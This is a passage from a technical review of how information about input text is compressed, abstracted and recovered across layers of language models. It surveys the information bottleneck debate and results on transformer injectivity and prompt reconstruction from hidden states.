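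Differences between the text samples may explain much of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues used separate passages on all kinds of subjects, whose representations can vary in many ways once a model encodes what each passage is about. Zhang and colleagues used successive steps of mathematical solutions, which have far more in common. The two groups also used different models and estimators. Until someone runs both kinds of text through the same model with the same estimator, neither a rise nor a fall in dimension is enough to identify an abstract layer.

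### The same sentence in two languages

Translations offer a more direct way to look for abstract content, because a sentence and its translation share a meaning but few words. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) fed sentences from novels to DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters. They paired English with Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian, using between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs.

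At each layer they calculated the information imbalance between the two languages. Suppose there are 1,001 sentence pairs, and the English vectors for sentences 12 and 40 are nearest neighbours. The Italian vector for sentence 40 then has a rank from 1 to 1,000, based on its distance from the Italian vector for sentence 12. If these ranks average 50 across all the sentences, the imbalance is 0.1. If they average 500, it is about 1, the value expected when the arrangement of the English vectors is unrelated to that of the Italian vectors.

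The imbalance was lowest in the central layers and higher at both ends for all six language pairs. Hungarian had the same profile with weaker predictability throughout. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar profiles, and the larger models had lower imbalance, mostly in the inner layers. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that sentences no longer matched their translations, the imbalance was 1 at every layer.

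The result depended on how they represented a sentence. The average of the last 20 tokens' vectors predicted the translation much better than the final token's vector did, so the shared meaning is spread over many positions. Studies that use only the last token, such as Cheng and colleagues', therefore miss some of it.

In the middle of the network, English and Italian predicted each other about equally well, but in the last quarter English was the better predictor. The other languages tested showed the same trend. This is roughly what we would expect under the abstraction-and-return view, with a shared representation in the middle and differences between languages growing again as the model gets closer to producing text in one of them. However, predictability was still higher at the last layer than at the first, so the return is only partial.

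Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether the training objective matters outside language. They gave two image models 1,000 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing two examples of the same kind of object. ImageGPT predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a left-to-right language model predicts tokens. DINOv2 learns to produce matching vectors for altered versions of the same image, and its final layer serves as input to other tasks.

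In ImageGPT, which had to output pixels, the imbalance reached its minimum of about 0.65 at 42% of the depth and rose to about 0.85 at the last layer, a turn away from shared content. In DINOv2, which had to output a general description, it fell to about 0.35 at the last layer, with no late rise. The two models also differ in size, design and input resolution, so the comparison is less clean than the one Voita and colleagues made. Like theirs, though, it suggests that a late return depends on the training objective and is not a general property of deep transformers.

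The translation results support the claim that shared content is most prominent in the middle layers, but they don't show whether the wording has been lost, because they don't measure how much surface information those layers hold. A vector could store a sentence's language along one direction and its meaning along hundreds of others. The sentence's neighbours would then depend mostly on meaning, even though the vector still encoded the language.

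### Form and meaning measured together

de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, measured both sides of this question in one model. They studied a version of XLM-R, a masked language model with 12 layers, on 36 languages. Because XLM-R is a masked model, the 2019 results would predict a late recovery of surface information.

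Their method compares three sentences at a time, without training a classifier. In the language test, sentence X might be *The shop is closed* in English. Sentence A is another English sentence, such as *My brother plays chess*, and sentence B is the French translation of A. The model passes if X lies closer to A, which shares its language, than to B. In the meaning test, A is the French translation of X, and B is a French sentence that means something else. The model passes if X lies closer to A. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either test. They ran about 100,000 comparisons for each of 630 pairs of languages.

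In the fully trained model, the language score was highest in the lower layers, declined with depth, levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. The meaning score started lower, climbed quickly, and stayed high through the upper layers, with a slight dip in the last. These results fit the early part of the abstraction-and-return account well, since the representation shifts from form to meaning with depth.

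These results fit the idea of a return poorly. The return happened only in the last of 12 layers, whereas in the earlier masked model token identity came back over the top two of six. The meaning score barely declined, so there is no clear abstract middle with surface form on both sides, and the model stays abstract for most of its upper half. Several middle layers also did moderately well on both tests. De Seyssel and colleagues found that the two scores were negatively correlated across layers (rank correlation −0.66), but they do not regard this as a strict trade-off.

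Their measure may be too coarse to detect the return of information about individual words. They averaged the vectors across each sentence, and a model could restore every token in its top layers without making English sentences much more similar to each other. A sentence's language and its tokens are both surface information, but the amount of information about one can change without a similar change in the other.

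### Output information near the end

If late layers shift towards predicting the next word, output information should rise towards the end of the model. Voita and colleagues saw it rise in their six-layer left-to-right model. But in *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) found that in deeper models it peaks before the last layer and then drops.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models including two sizes of GPT-2 on question-answering and reasoning tasks, and estimated the mutual information between each layer's last-position vector and the embedding of the correct next token. In one artificial arithmetic task, each input listed the terms of a sequence that increases by a fixed step and wraps round at a number called the modulus, with a random number attached to every term as noise. With a modulus of 5, a start of 1 and a step of 2, the sequence runs 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, then repeats.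 The model had to predict the tenth term. Training used a modulus of 13, and the harder half of the test used other moduli between 5 and 25.

They also measured how many answers were right when the model stopped after a given layer. For the last five layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 12, they report:

| Layer | Estimated output information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
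| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues call the peak a generalization ridge. They interpret the layers at the peak as holding features that transfer to new problems, and the later layers as memorising patterns in the training data. In this model the peak falls at layers 10 and 11 of 12, although they describe it as lying in intermediate layers.

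The numbers do not support their interpretation very well either. Accuracy on unfamiliar moduli drops by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, while the estimate stays level. The estimate then falls by more than half between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy on those moduli changes by only 1.5 points. Accuracy on modulus 13 is also 100% at layer 12. If the model can always produce the right answer from a vector, that vector must hold all the information about the answer, so for those problems the fall in the estimate cannot be a loss of output information. It more likely reflects a change in how the vectors are arranged, which affects the estimate because it is calculated from the similarities between them.

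Chang and colleagues have separate evidence, which does not rely on an information estimate, that the last layers are more specialised. They multiplied each layer's contribution by an adjustable factor and trained only these factors. Training on unfamiliar problems gave the final layers less weight than training on familiar ones did.

The peak also depends on depth. On a task about family relationships, GPT-2 cut down to eight layers had no peak, and its output information rose through to the last layer. A nine-layer version had a shallow peak, and the full model had a clear one. This could explain why Voita and colleagues, whose models had six layers, saw only a rise.

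The peak's position also changes with the target. In a test on news summaries, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model generate 50 tokens, and used the whole reference summary as Y instead of the next token. Output information then peaked in the early to intermediate layers and declined towards the end. This result fits the abstraction-and-return view better than the arithmetic does. The content of a whole summary matters most while the model is computing the content of its output, and the final layers only select one token.

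### Emotion as the target

When researchers use the next token as Y, they cannot easily distinguish abstract content from preparation for a particular word, because the token is itself part of the surface text. In *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025) used a more abstract target, the emotion a speaker expresses in a short dialogue, and reported results for Llama 3.1 8B.

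First they constructed a vector for every emotion at each layer. For joy, they asked the model to interpret a joyful dialogue from the perspective of the emotion "joyful", asked again with the wrong emotion, and subtracted one set of internal vectors from the other. They removed noise from many such differences to get a direction that represented joy. They then projected the vectors of each test dialogue onto the direction of its correct emotion and summed the results over all tokens. Finally, they estimated the sum's mutual information with the emotion vector and, separately, with the same projection at the first layer.

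Both estimates fluctuated in the early layers. From layer 12 to layer 28, information about the first layer gradually fell and information about the emotion rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its input towards the relevant emotion. They report no return within this range of layers. In their account, the model draws the emotion back out later, as it generates its answer.

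The projection undermines this conclusion. When Yang and colleagues project the vector for a joyful dialogue onto the direction for joy, the result lies along that direction whatever the original vector contained. Someone who knew the directions for all the emotions could read the correct label off the projected vector, even if the original vector contained no information about how the speaker felt. The procedure therefore adds information about the label to the variable before measuring how much of that information the variable contains. The other estimate compares two such projections, so it does not measure information about the full input.

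In the same study, adding the correct emotion's direction at the fourth and fifth generated tokens raised accuracy from 35% to 82%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 11%. These directions therefore influence the model, which can use such information when someone supplies it. The experiment does not show that the middle layers had extracted that information from the dialogue. A sounder test of the information claim would project every dialogue onto all the emotion directions, without using its label.

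### Stages of inference

Some researchers divide a model's depth into stages according to what the layers do, without estimating information about the input. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones and observed how this affected the model's predictions. They propose four stages. In detokenization, the first layers combine raw tokens with their immediate context, so that the pieces of a word or name represent a single thing. Feature engineering then builds more specific information about the subject and the task. In prediction ensembling, the stream begins to align with the vocabulary as the model assembles candidates for the next token. Residual sharpening, in the last layers, removes features that no longer help and makes the choice of token clearer.

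The first two stages correspond to the move from tokens to abstract content, and the last two to the turn back to words. Zhang and colleagues cite this work for a symmetrical pattern of detokenization in the early layers and tokenization in the late ones. The symmetry is only partial, because the first layers combine tokens already in the input, while the last layers produce the next token, which usually differs from the one the model read at that position. The four stages therefore describe a return to words in the left-to-right sense, where the model predicts the next token. Residual sharpening also discards information, which would make the late layers less likely to recover the input.

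Lombardo and colleagues also found three phases, using a different method. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a correction that translates its vectors into the form the output step reads, then tracked how the directions that carry the prediction change with depth. In the first phase, which takes up 20% of the layers on average, the model introduces a set of candidate tokens. In the second (59%) it narrows them down, and in the third (21%) it writes the chosen token in the form the output step reads.

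In this scheme, the model starts predicting the next word in its early layers. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the corrected vectors at layer 1 ranked the model's eventual choice first among about 100,000 tokens at about 20% of positions. Many of these are probably easy cases, in which the current word alone makes the next one likely. When Lombardo and colleagues applied the model's own output step to the same layers without a correction, it almost never identified the eventual choice before the final phase. A researcher using only the uncorrected reading would conclude that the prediction appears suddenly near the end, but part of that late change is the model reformatting a prediction it has been refining since the first layer.

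## The case against compression

The compression view and the abstraction-and-return view both rely on estimates of input information. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers questioned what such estimates measure, because they found that the compression phase reported in 2017 could appear or vanish depending on the activation function or the placement of the bins. Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since they used small feed-forward networks and image classifiers, not language models. But one of their arguments concerns what mutual information means in any network without randomness, so it applies equally to transformers.

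Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had written that the compression phase could explain the success of deep learning if their findings held for networks and tasks in general. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They split the theory into three claims: networks first fit and then compress, compression causes good performance on new data, and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of these holds in general.

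### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe and colleagues started from the original code and reproduced the original result. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Tanh flattens out at both ends, near −1 and 1, while ReLU is flat on one side only and has no upper limit. Because ReLU has no fixed range to divide into bins, they divided the range between the lowest and highest activations across all of training into 100 equal bins.

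In every ReLU layer, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. A larger network trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU. Other activation functions followed the same pattern. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gradually than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none.

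Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the paper was under review, in a public post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". As Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), they wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators. One adds a fixed amount of noise to each activation, and the other uses distances between nearest neighbours. Both again showed compression with tanh and none with ReLU.

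The 2018 conference version states that ReLU does not exhibit a compression phase. The 2019 version narrows this claim slightly by adding "under standard training procedures". *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, takes the result as evidence against a universal compression phase at the end of training, but not against compression itself.

### One neuron

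To find out why tanh behaves differently, Saxe and colleagues studied a single hidden neuron. Its input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its activation is tanh(wx), where w is a weight. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and let T be the bin that the activation falls into. The input determines the bin, so the information T has about the input is simply the entropy of T, which has an exact value for each weight:

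| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins | Binned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.02 bits |

At w = 0.1, the activations occupy only the few bins around zero. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. As w grows further, the activations concentrate in the two end bins, and the estimate falls toward 1 bit because T indicates little more than whether x was positive or negative.

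The rise and fall in measured information comes entirely from binning the activations. The neuron itself loses no information about x, because tanh(wx) is one-to-one for any nonzero w. Different inputs always give different activations, so x can be calculated from the exact activation.

With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs all fall in the bin at zero. The positive half spread over more bins as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising, by about half a bit for each doubling of w once they cover many bins.

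This matters for training because networks usually start with small weights that then grow. Saxe and colleagues point out that this growth is hard to avoid in a tanh network. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only a nearly linear function of its input, and most tasks require more than that. In their replication, the activations of the last three layers gathered at the two ends of tanh's range. Growing weights alone could therefore produce the leftward turn that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed to forgetting.

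Saxe and colleagues then changed only the placement of the bins, spacing them evenly over wx, the input to the tanh function. This made the bins for the activation very narrow near −1 and 1, and most layers of the same tanh network no longer showed compression.

### The argument from determinism

The choice of bins has so much influence because the exact mutual information hardly changes. Once its weights are fixed, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the input is continuous, the activations are generally continuous too, and specifying one exactly takes infinitely many digits. A layer that passes on all these digits has infinite mutual information with the input. Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger proved in 2019 that this is the case for many common activation functions, including tanh, as Geiger notes in his 2020 review of the field,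 *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*.

Researchers could avoid the infinity by treating the data set as the whole world of possible inputs. With N equally likely examples, input information is then at most log₂ N. A layer reaches this maximum whenever every example has its own activations, however close together they lie. In most networks this is already true of the random starting weights, and training rarely changes it. For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task, the answer is 12 bits before, during and after training. (Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to language models, whose internal vectors almost always differ for different prompts.)

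The exact value is therefore either infinite or constant, so any change in the curve during training comes from the bins or noise that researchers add to measure it. Saxe and colleagues checked this by giving a separate bin to every number the computer could represent. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest, highest layers of the tanh network dropped, near the end of training, when the activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer could no longer represent the differences between them. The drop was a real loss of information, but a small one, unlike the large, steady compression in the 2017 plots.

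Adding noise or bins for the measurement also removes the properties that made mutual information attractive. Mutual information should not change when an invertible function rescales a layer, but the noisy version does. For example, suppose one linear network multiplies its input x by 3 and then by 1, while another multiplies it by 1 and then by 3. Their outputs are identical, but if x has variance 1 and we add noise of variance 1 to the middle value, its measured information about the input is ½ log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, in the first network and ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, in the second.

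Estimates can also violate the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a feed-forward network in which the estimated input information was higher in the fourth hidden layer than in the third throughout training. The third layer had 2 neurons and the fourth had 12, so the fourth had more combinations of bins to fill.

### What happens to the bottleneck objective

Amjad and Geiger argued that minimising the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), is an ill-posed problem for deterministic networks. If the input information is infinite for nearly every choice of weights, so is the objective, and minimising it can't identify a good network. On a finite data set of N examples, every network that keeps the examples distinct has the same input information, log₂ N, and the same output information, so a trained network and a random one have the same objective value. The objective changes only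 when the representations of some examples become identical, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't minimise it.

The objective also does not account for whether the rest of the network can use a representation. As Geiger notes, a layer can hold all the information about the label while the network still predicts the label poorly, because the later layers cannot extract that information.

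*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (2019), by Artemy Kolchinsky, Brendan Tracey and Steven Van Kuyk, examines a different difficulty, which arises when Y is a deterministic function of X. In many classification data sets, each input has exactly one label, as each of the eight words in the earlier example had exactly one verb. The bottleneck curve for those words rose along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) and then ran flat.

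On such a curve, the best representation switches from the constant to number alone as β passes 1, so changing β does not trace out a range of trade-offs. At exactly 1, every point on the diagonal scores the same. Trivial representations can also reach the points in between. For example, one that records the word's number half the time, at random, and is otherwise blank has half a bit of input information and half a bit of output information, so it lies on the curve.

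A deterministic label also removes the supposed trade-off between layers. If a network classifies every input correctly, its output contains all the information about the label, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. All the layers then sit at the same height on the plane, so more compression in one layer doesn't come with worse prediction. The problem is less serious when the relation between input and label is noisy, as it is in the 2017 task and in next-token prediction.

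### Gradient noise and generalisation

The 2017 explanation for compression was that training on small random batches makes the weights drift randomly. Saxe and colleagues removed this randomness by calculating every update from the full training set. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The researchers also saw the gradients turn noisy partway through training in networks that never compressed, so this transition does not by itself produce compression.

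They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. If the weights wander at random, separate training runs may end with quite different weights. But H(X|T) measures uncertainty about which input went into one particular network, so uncertainty about the weights across many runs gives no general reason to expect uncertainty about the input within one of them. Tishby (2018) still listed the random dynamics of training as the mechanism of compression in the slides for a September 2018 tutorial.

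Saxe and colleagues tested the link between compression and generalisation in linear networks, where each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs. For normally distributed inputs and a fixed amount of added noise, they could calculate the mutual information exactly, so the result did not depend on an estimator. None of these networks compressed. Some did well on new data and others overfitted badly, although their mutual information with the input changed similarly during training. A tanh network trained on 30% of the 2017 data compressed substantially but still overfitted modestly. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in these experiments.

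Saxe and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the linear case. All their inputs had the same variance, and no input direction was more likely than another to matter for the answer. In real data, the directions that vary most may also be the most relevant. They did not investigate whether compression appears in that case.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the compression view. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that were noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew, and the total showed no compression. A network can therefore lose irrelevant information, as Tishby had argued, without moving left on the information plane, because the horizontal axis measures only the total. But this loss took place during fitting and not in a later phase.

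### Compression with ReLU

Several groups soon found compression in ReLU networks by measuring it differently. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists a number of these results to defend the original claim.

Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) reset the bin boundaries for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin covered an equal share of the activations. According to Geiger, they saw compression in some ReLU networks but not on average. Depending on the random starting weights, information about the input could fall before it rose, rise before it fell, only rise, or stay the same. When they instead blurred the activations and scaled the blur to the layer's largest activation, ReLU networks compressed late in training. Clustering can explain this compression, but a change of scale cannot, because the blur grew along with the activations.

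They also found compression in ReLU networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Geiger suggests that the penalty may leave many neurons inactive, making ReLU behave more like a function that is flat at both ends. Another group used a neural network to estimate the information and found compression on MNIST only with weight decay. This finding fits the narrower claim of 2019, because the compression depended on the training procedure.

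Morteza Noshad and colleagues (2019) used a hash function that tends to give nearby activations the same value, and counted the collisions. They observed compression with both tanh and ReLU, including in a convolutional network. Lorenzen and colleagues report that Noshad's group also found the two phases in the disputed ReLU counterexample. This supports Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's complaint that the outcome depended on the estimator. It doesn't show that their estimate was correct, because the hash also treats nearby activations as the same. A layer can therefore produce collisions by drawing its activations together without losing information.

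Marylou Gabrié and colleagues (2019) applied a method from statistical physics to wide networks whose weights satisfied special conditions. They assumed very small noise, with a variance of 0.00001. In networks that combined linear and ReLU layers, input information fell throughout training, sometimes after a brief rise, so ReLU does not rule out compression. When every layer used a clipped version of tanh, the result depended on the starting weights. But compression did not coincide with improvement on new data, and they concluded that compression and generalisation may not be linked.

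Some defenders of the theory accept part of the original objection. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) confirms both the fitting and compression phases with tanh but reports that ReLU networks on MNIST may only fit, or may compress in only some layers. It adds an auxiliary function to the theory to account for the difference.

### Networks with real noise

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) dealt with the determinism problem by adding random noise to every neuron's output, both when the network ran and when they measured it. The layers then had finite information about the input and could actually lose it.

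For example, suppose four equally likely inputs give one neuron activations of −3, −1, 1 and 3, with noise that typically moves them by about 0.1. The inputs can almost always be told apart, so the neuron carries 2 bits. If training then moves the activations to −1.01, −0.99, 0.99 and 1.01, the noise makes the members of each pair almost impossible to tell apart, and the neuron carries only about 1 bit. Drawing the activations together has destroyed information that later layers can't recover, because they receive only the noisy value.

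Goldfeld and colleagues found that compression in their networks tracked this kind of clustering. Geiger reports that the activations were tightly clustered at the epochs when input information was low, and that during training the distances between inputs of the same class became much smaller than those between classes. Input information could also rise and fall several times in one training run, which does not look like two orderly phases. The tanh networks stopped compressing when Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weight matrices nearly orthonormal, which limited how far a layer could stretch or squash its activations.

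In these noisy networks, geometric compression also reduces information, so both sides can cite the result as support. Compression did occur, as Tishby had argued, but the arrangement of the activations relative to the noise caused it. In a deterministic network, the same clustering would leave the information intact. Goldfeld and colleagues proposed studying clustering directly, since it can occur in either kind of network. Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks are too different from ordinary ones for the results to carry over directly.

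Other networks with a finite number of states give no clearer support for a separate compression phase. One group calculated the information exactly in networks whose neurons switch randomly between two values. Information about both the input and the output rose throughout training, even when the training objective explicitly rewarded compression. Another group saw all layers fit and compress at the same time in networks whose weights and activations could only be −1 or 1.

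### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute without adding noise. They restricted each neuron to 256 possible values and rounded its activation to the nearest one before passing it on. Earlier studies binned activations only for analysis, while the network itself used the full values. Here the next layer received the rounded value, so later layers also lost any information the rounding removed. The researchers could then count the states of each layer and calculate the information exactly.

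They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 task. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer and the output layer went through a compression phase, while the earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. In the ReLU networks, only the output layer compressed, and the last hidden layer gained a little information about the input after about 1,800 epochs. Binning alone therefore does not explain the 2017 result, but Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks do not compress.

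Lorenzen and colleagues did find compression in a ReLU network trained on MNIST. Its hidden layers had 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, and small compression phases appeared at around 1,500 epochs. The last hidden layer has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible states, fewer than the 70,000 images in the full data set, so some images have to share a state. This network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their input information stayed at its maximum because they had enough states for every image to keep its own.

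Compression appeared where the layers were narrow enough to lose information, while the networks that performed better lost almost none, so the result is less useful for explaining successful networks. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that exact information planes are a limited tool for studying deep learning, and admit that they had hoped to resolve the dispute but did not.

They also repeated the earlier binned measurements with different numbers of bins. Using 30 bins for tanh reproduced the 2017 plots, and using 100 bins for ReLU reproduced the critics' plots. With 30 bins for ReLU, the estimate violated the data processing inequality.

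### Geiger's review

Geiger compared 20 lines of research that had plotted networks on the information plane during training. Compression appeared in six, was absent in five, and was inconsistent in nine. One of the five, by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alexander Alemi, used infinite collections of infinitely wide networks to make the information finite.

Geiger sides with the critics on most points. He accepts that compression in a deterministic network usually cannot be a loss of information, and that it is less common than the first papers suggested. He also finds stronger evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation than for one. Networks with wide or convolutional layers often kept every example distinct and still performed well, as did networks designed to be invertible. He therefore sees no need for a network to learn a minimal sufficient statistic, the central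 idea of the 2015 paper.

But he does not think the critics could refute the original findings just by using another estimator. A fall measured with fixed bins does not contradict a rise measured with adaptive bins, because the two plots show different quantities under the same axis labels. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi still cite his warning about estimators in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input, and do not present the result as Shannon information.

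Geiger also concedes that many of the proponents' plots show something real. Estimates based on bins, added noise or nearest-neighbour distances all depend on how close together the activations are, so a falling estimate often means that a layer has clustered its activations or moved them into a smaller region. He considers the information plane a valid way to follow such changes during training, because it summarises a whole layer in two numbers per epoch. He accepts that the plane can show actual information for networks with real noise or few possible states, provided that the estimator suits the network and the data set is large enough.

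## Can a residual stream lose information and regain it?

The abstraction-and-return view requires surface information to disappear in the middle layers and return near the output. The data processing inequality means that a whole layer cannot regain lost information about the text, but a single position's stream can regain information from other positions.

### One position and the whole layer

If Hₗ stands for the streams at all positions of layer l, and X for the whole text, the limit on a whole layer is

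I(X; Hₗ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Hₗ)

In a left-to-right model, the new stream at position t also depends on the old streams at earlier positions, so the limit for the current token xₜ is looser:

I(xₜ; hₜ at layer l+1) ≤ I(xₜ; h₁, …, hₜ at layer l)

Earlier positions can help a stream regain information about xₜ, even though a left-to-right model computes their streams without access to xₜ. Suppose a text consists of two tokens, c and x, each an independent random bit. The first layer replaces x at the second position with x XOR c, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The second layer fetches c from the first position and uses it to recover x.

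| Layer | First position | Second position | Second position's information about x | Whole layer's information about the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | c | x | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | c | x XOR c | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | c | x | 1 bit | 2 bits |

At layer 1, the second position is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 whatever x is, so it gives no information about x by itself. Neither does the first position, but the two together determine x. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) deals with such cases by examining each connection in a network both alone and together with sets of other connections.

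A residual stream can carry out these steps by addition. If +1 and −1 represent the bits, XOR becomes multiplication. The attention step copies c into a spare coordinate, which changes the second position from (x, 0) to (x, c). The MLP then adds (xc − x, −c), leaving (xc, 0). It has to erase the copy of c because x can be calculated from xc and c together. The next layer copies c again and multiplies xc by it, which restores x because c² = 1.

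The masking in this example only works against someone who doesn't know c. For a reader who knows the preceding text, the earlier streams hold no surprises, so the usual inequality applies to position t after all:

I(xₜ; hₜ at layer l+1 | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ≤ I(xₜ; hₜ at layer l | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In the example, this quantity is 1 bit at every layer. If it falls in a left-to-right model, later layers cannot restore the difference and can at most guess the token from its context. A stream that had lost *Obama* completely could still regain most of the information if the preceding word was *Barack*.

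A bidirectional model, in which every position can read every other, can lose and regain information more easily. The first position can store a plain copy of x, the second can erase x entirely, and a later layer can copy x back to the second position. The masked language model in which Voita and colleagues saw token identity recover was bidirectional, so their curve does not violate any theorem. The partial recovery of input words that Cheng and colleagues found in left-to-right models also doesn't require masking, because most of those words came before the position they measured, and attention could read them again from their own positions.

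### Why different prompts give different vectors

The XOR example depends on exact cancellation. If the layer removed only 99.99% of x, the second position would hold xc + 0.0001x. This takes a different value for each of the four possible texts (1.0001, 0.9999, −0.9999 and −1.0001), so the vector would determine both bits.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in an idealised left-to-right transformer, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different final-layer vectors at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth (specifically, real-analytic) components, and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes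 between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With two weights, for example, w₁ = w₂ defines a line in the plane, and a random point almost never lies on it. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ at the last token, the network can pass the embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first token that differs. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that fail to separate at least one pair also form a set with no volume. A gradient descent step can distort the space of weights, but it almost never maps a region with volume onto a set with none.

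*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last token's vector at each layer. Every position in a left-to-right model is the last position of some shorter prompt, so the result covers every position. In the idealised model, the exact vector at each position identifies the whole text up to that point, so it keeps the maximum information about that position's token at every layer. This agrees with the earlier argument that exact mutual information in a deterministic network is constant.

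Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same vector. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and no distance came near their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, tried every possible next token after each, and found no collisions. These are tiny samples of the possible prompts, so the results are consistent with the theorem but add little proof. Von Strauss found that distances stay roughly stable once they are corrected for the growing length of the vectors, so the growth in distance with depth isn't a gain in information.

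### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from one layer's vectors at every position. It starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour.

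The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions. If each position can be checked separately, a 10-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 requires at most 320,000 trials. With only the last vector, an exhaustive search would cover about 10⁴⁵ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also uses the vectors at every position, likewise distinguishes between whether a single right answer exists and how hard it is to compute.

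SIPIT's success shows only that hₜ identifies the token at position t when the preceding text is known, because SIPIT has already recovered that text by the time it reaches t. It would therefore succeed even at layer 1 of the XOR example, where it would recover c first and then use it to work out x.

### What finite precision changes

Computers store vectors with limited precision, so vectors that differ in theory can become identical in practice. According to Von Strauss, this cannot happen if every vector moves by less than m/2, where m is the distance between the two closest vectors in the set. Rounding d coordinates to multiples of a step δ moves a vector by at most √d · δ/2, so a step smaller than m/√d is safe. With 4,096 coordinates and the distances reported for Llama-3.1-8B, this limit is about 0.0097 at the last layer but only 0.000016 at the first. A larger step may also be safe,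 since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and found no collisions at the models' normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations. That is a weaker test of whether the stream loses information, because rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose vectors can still be precise.

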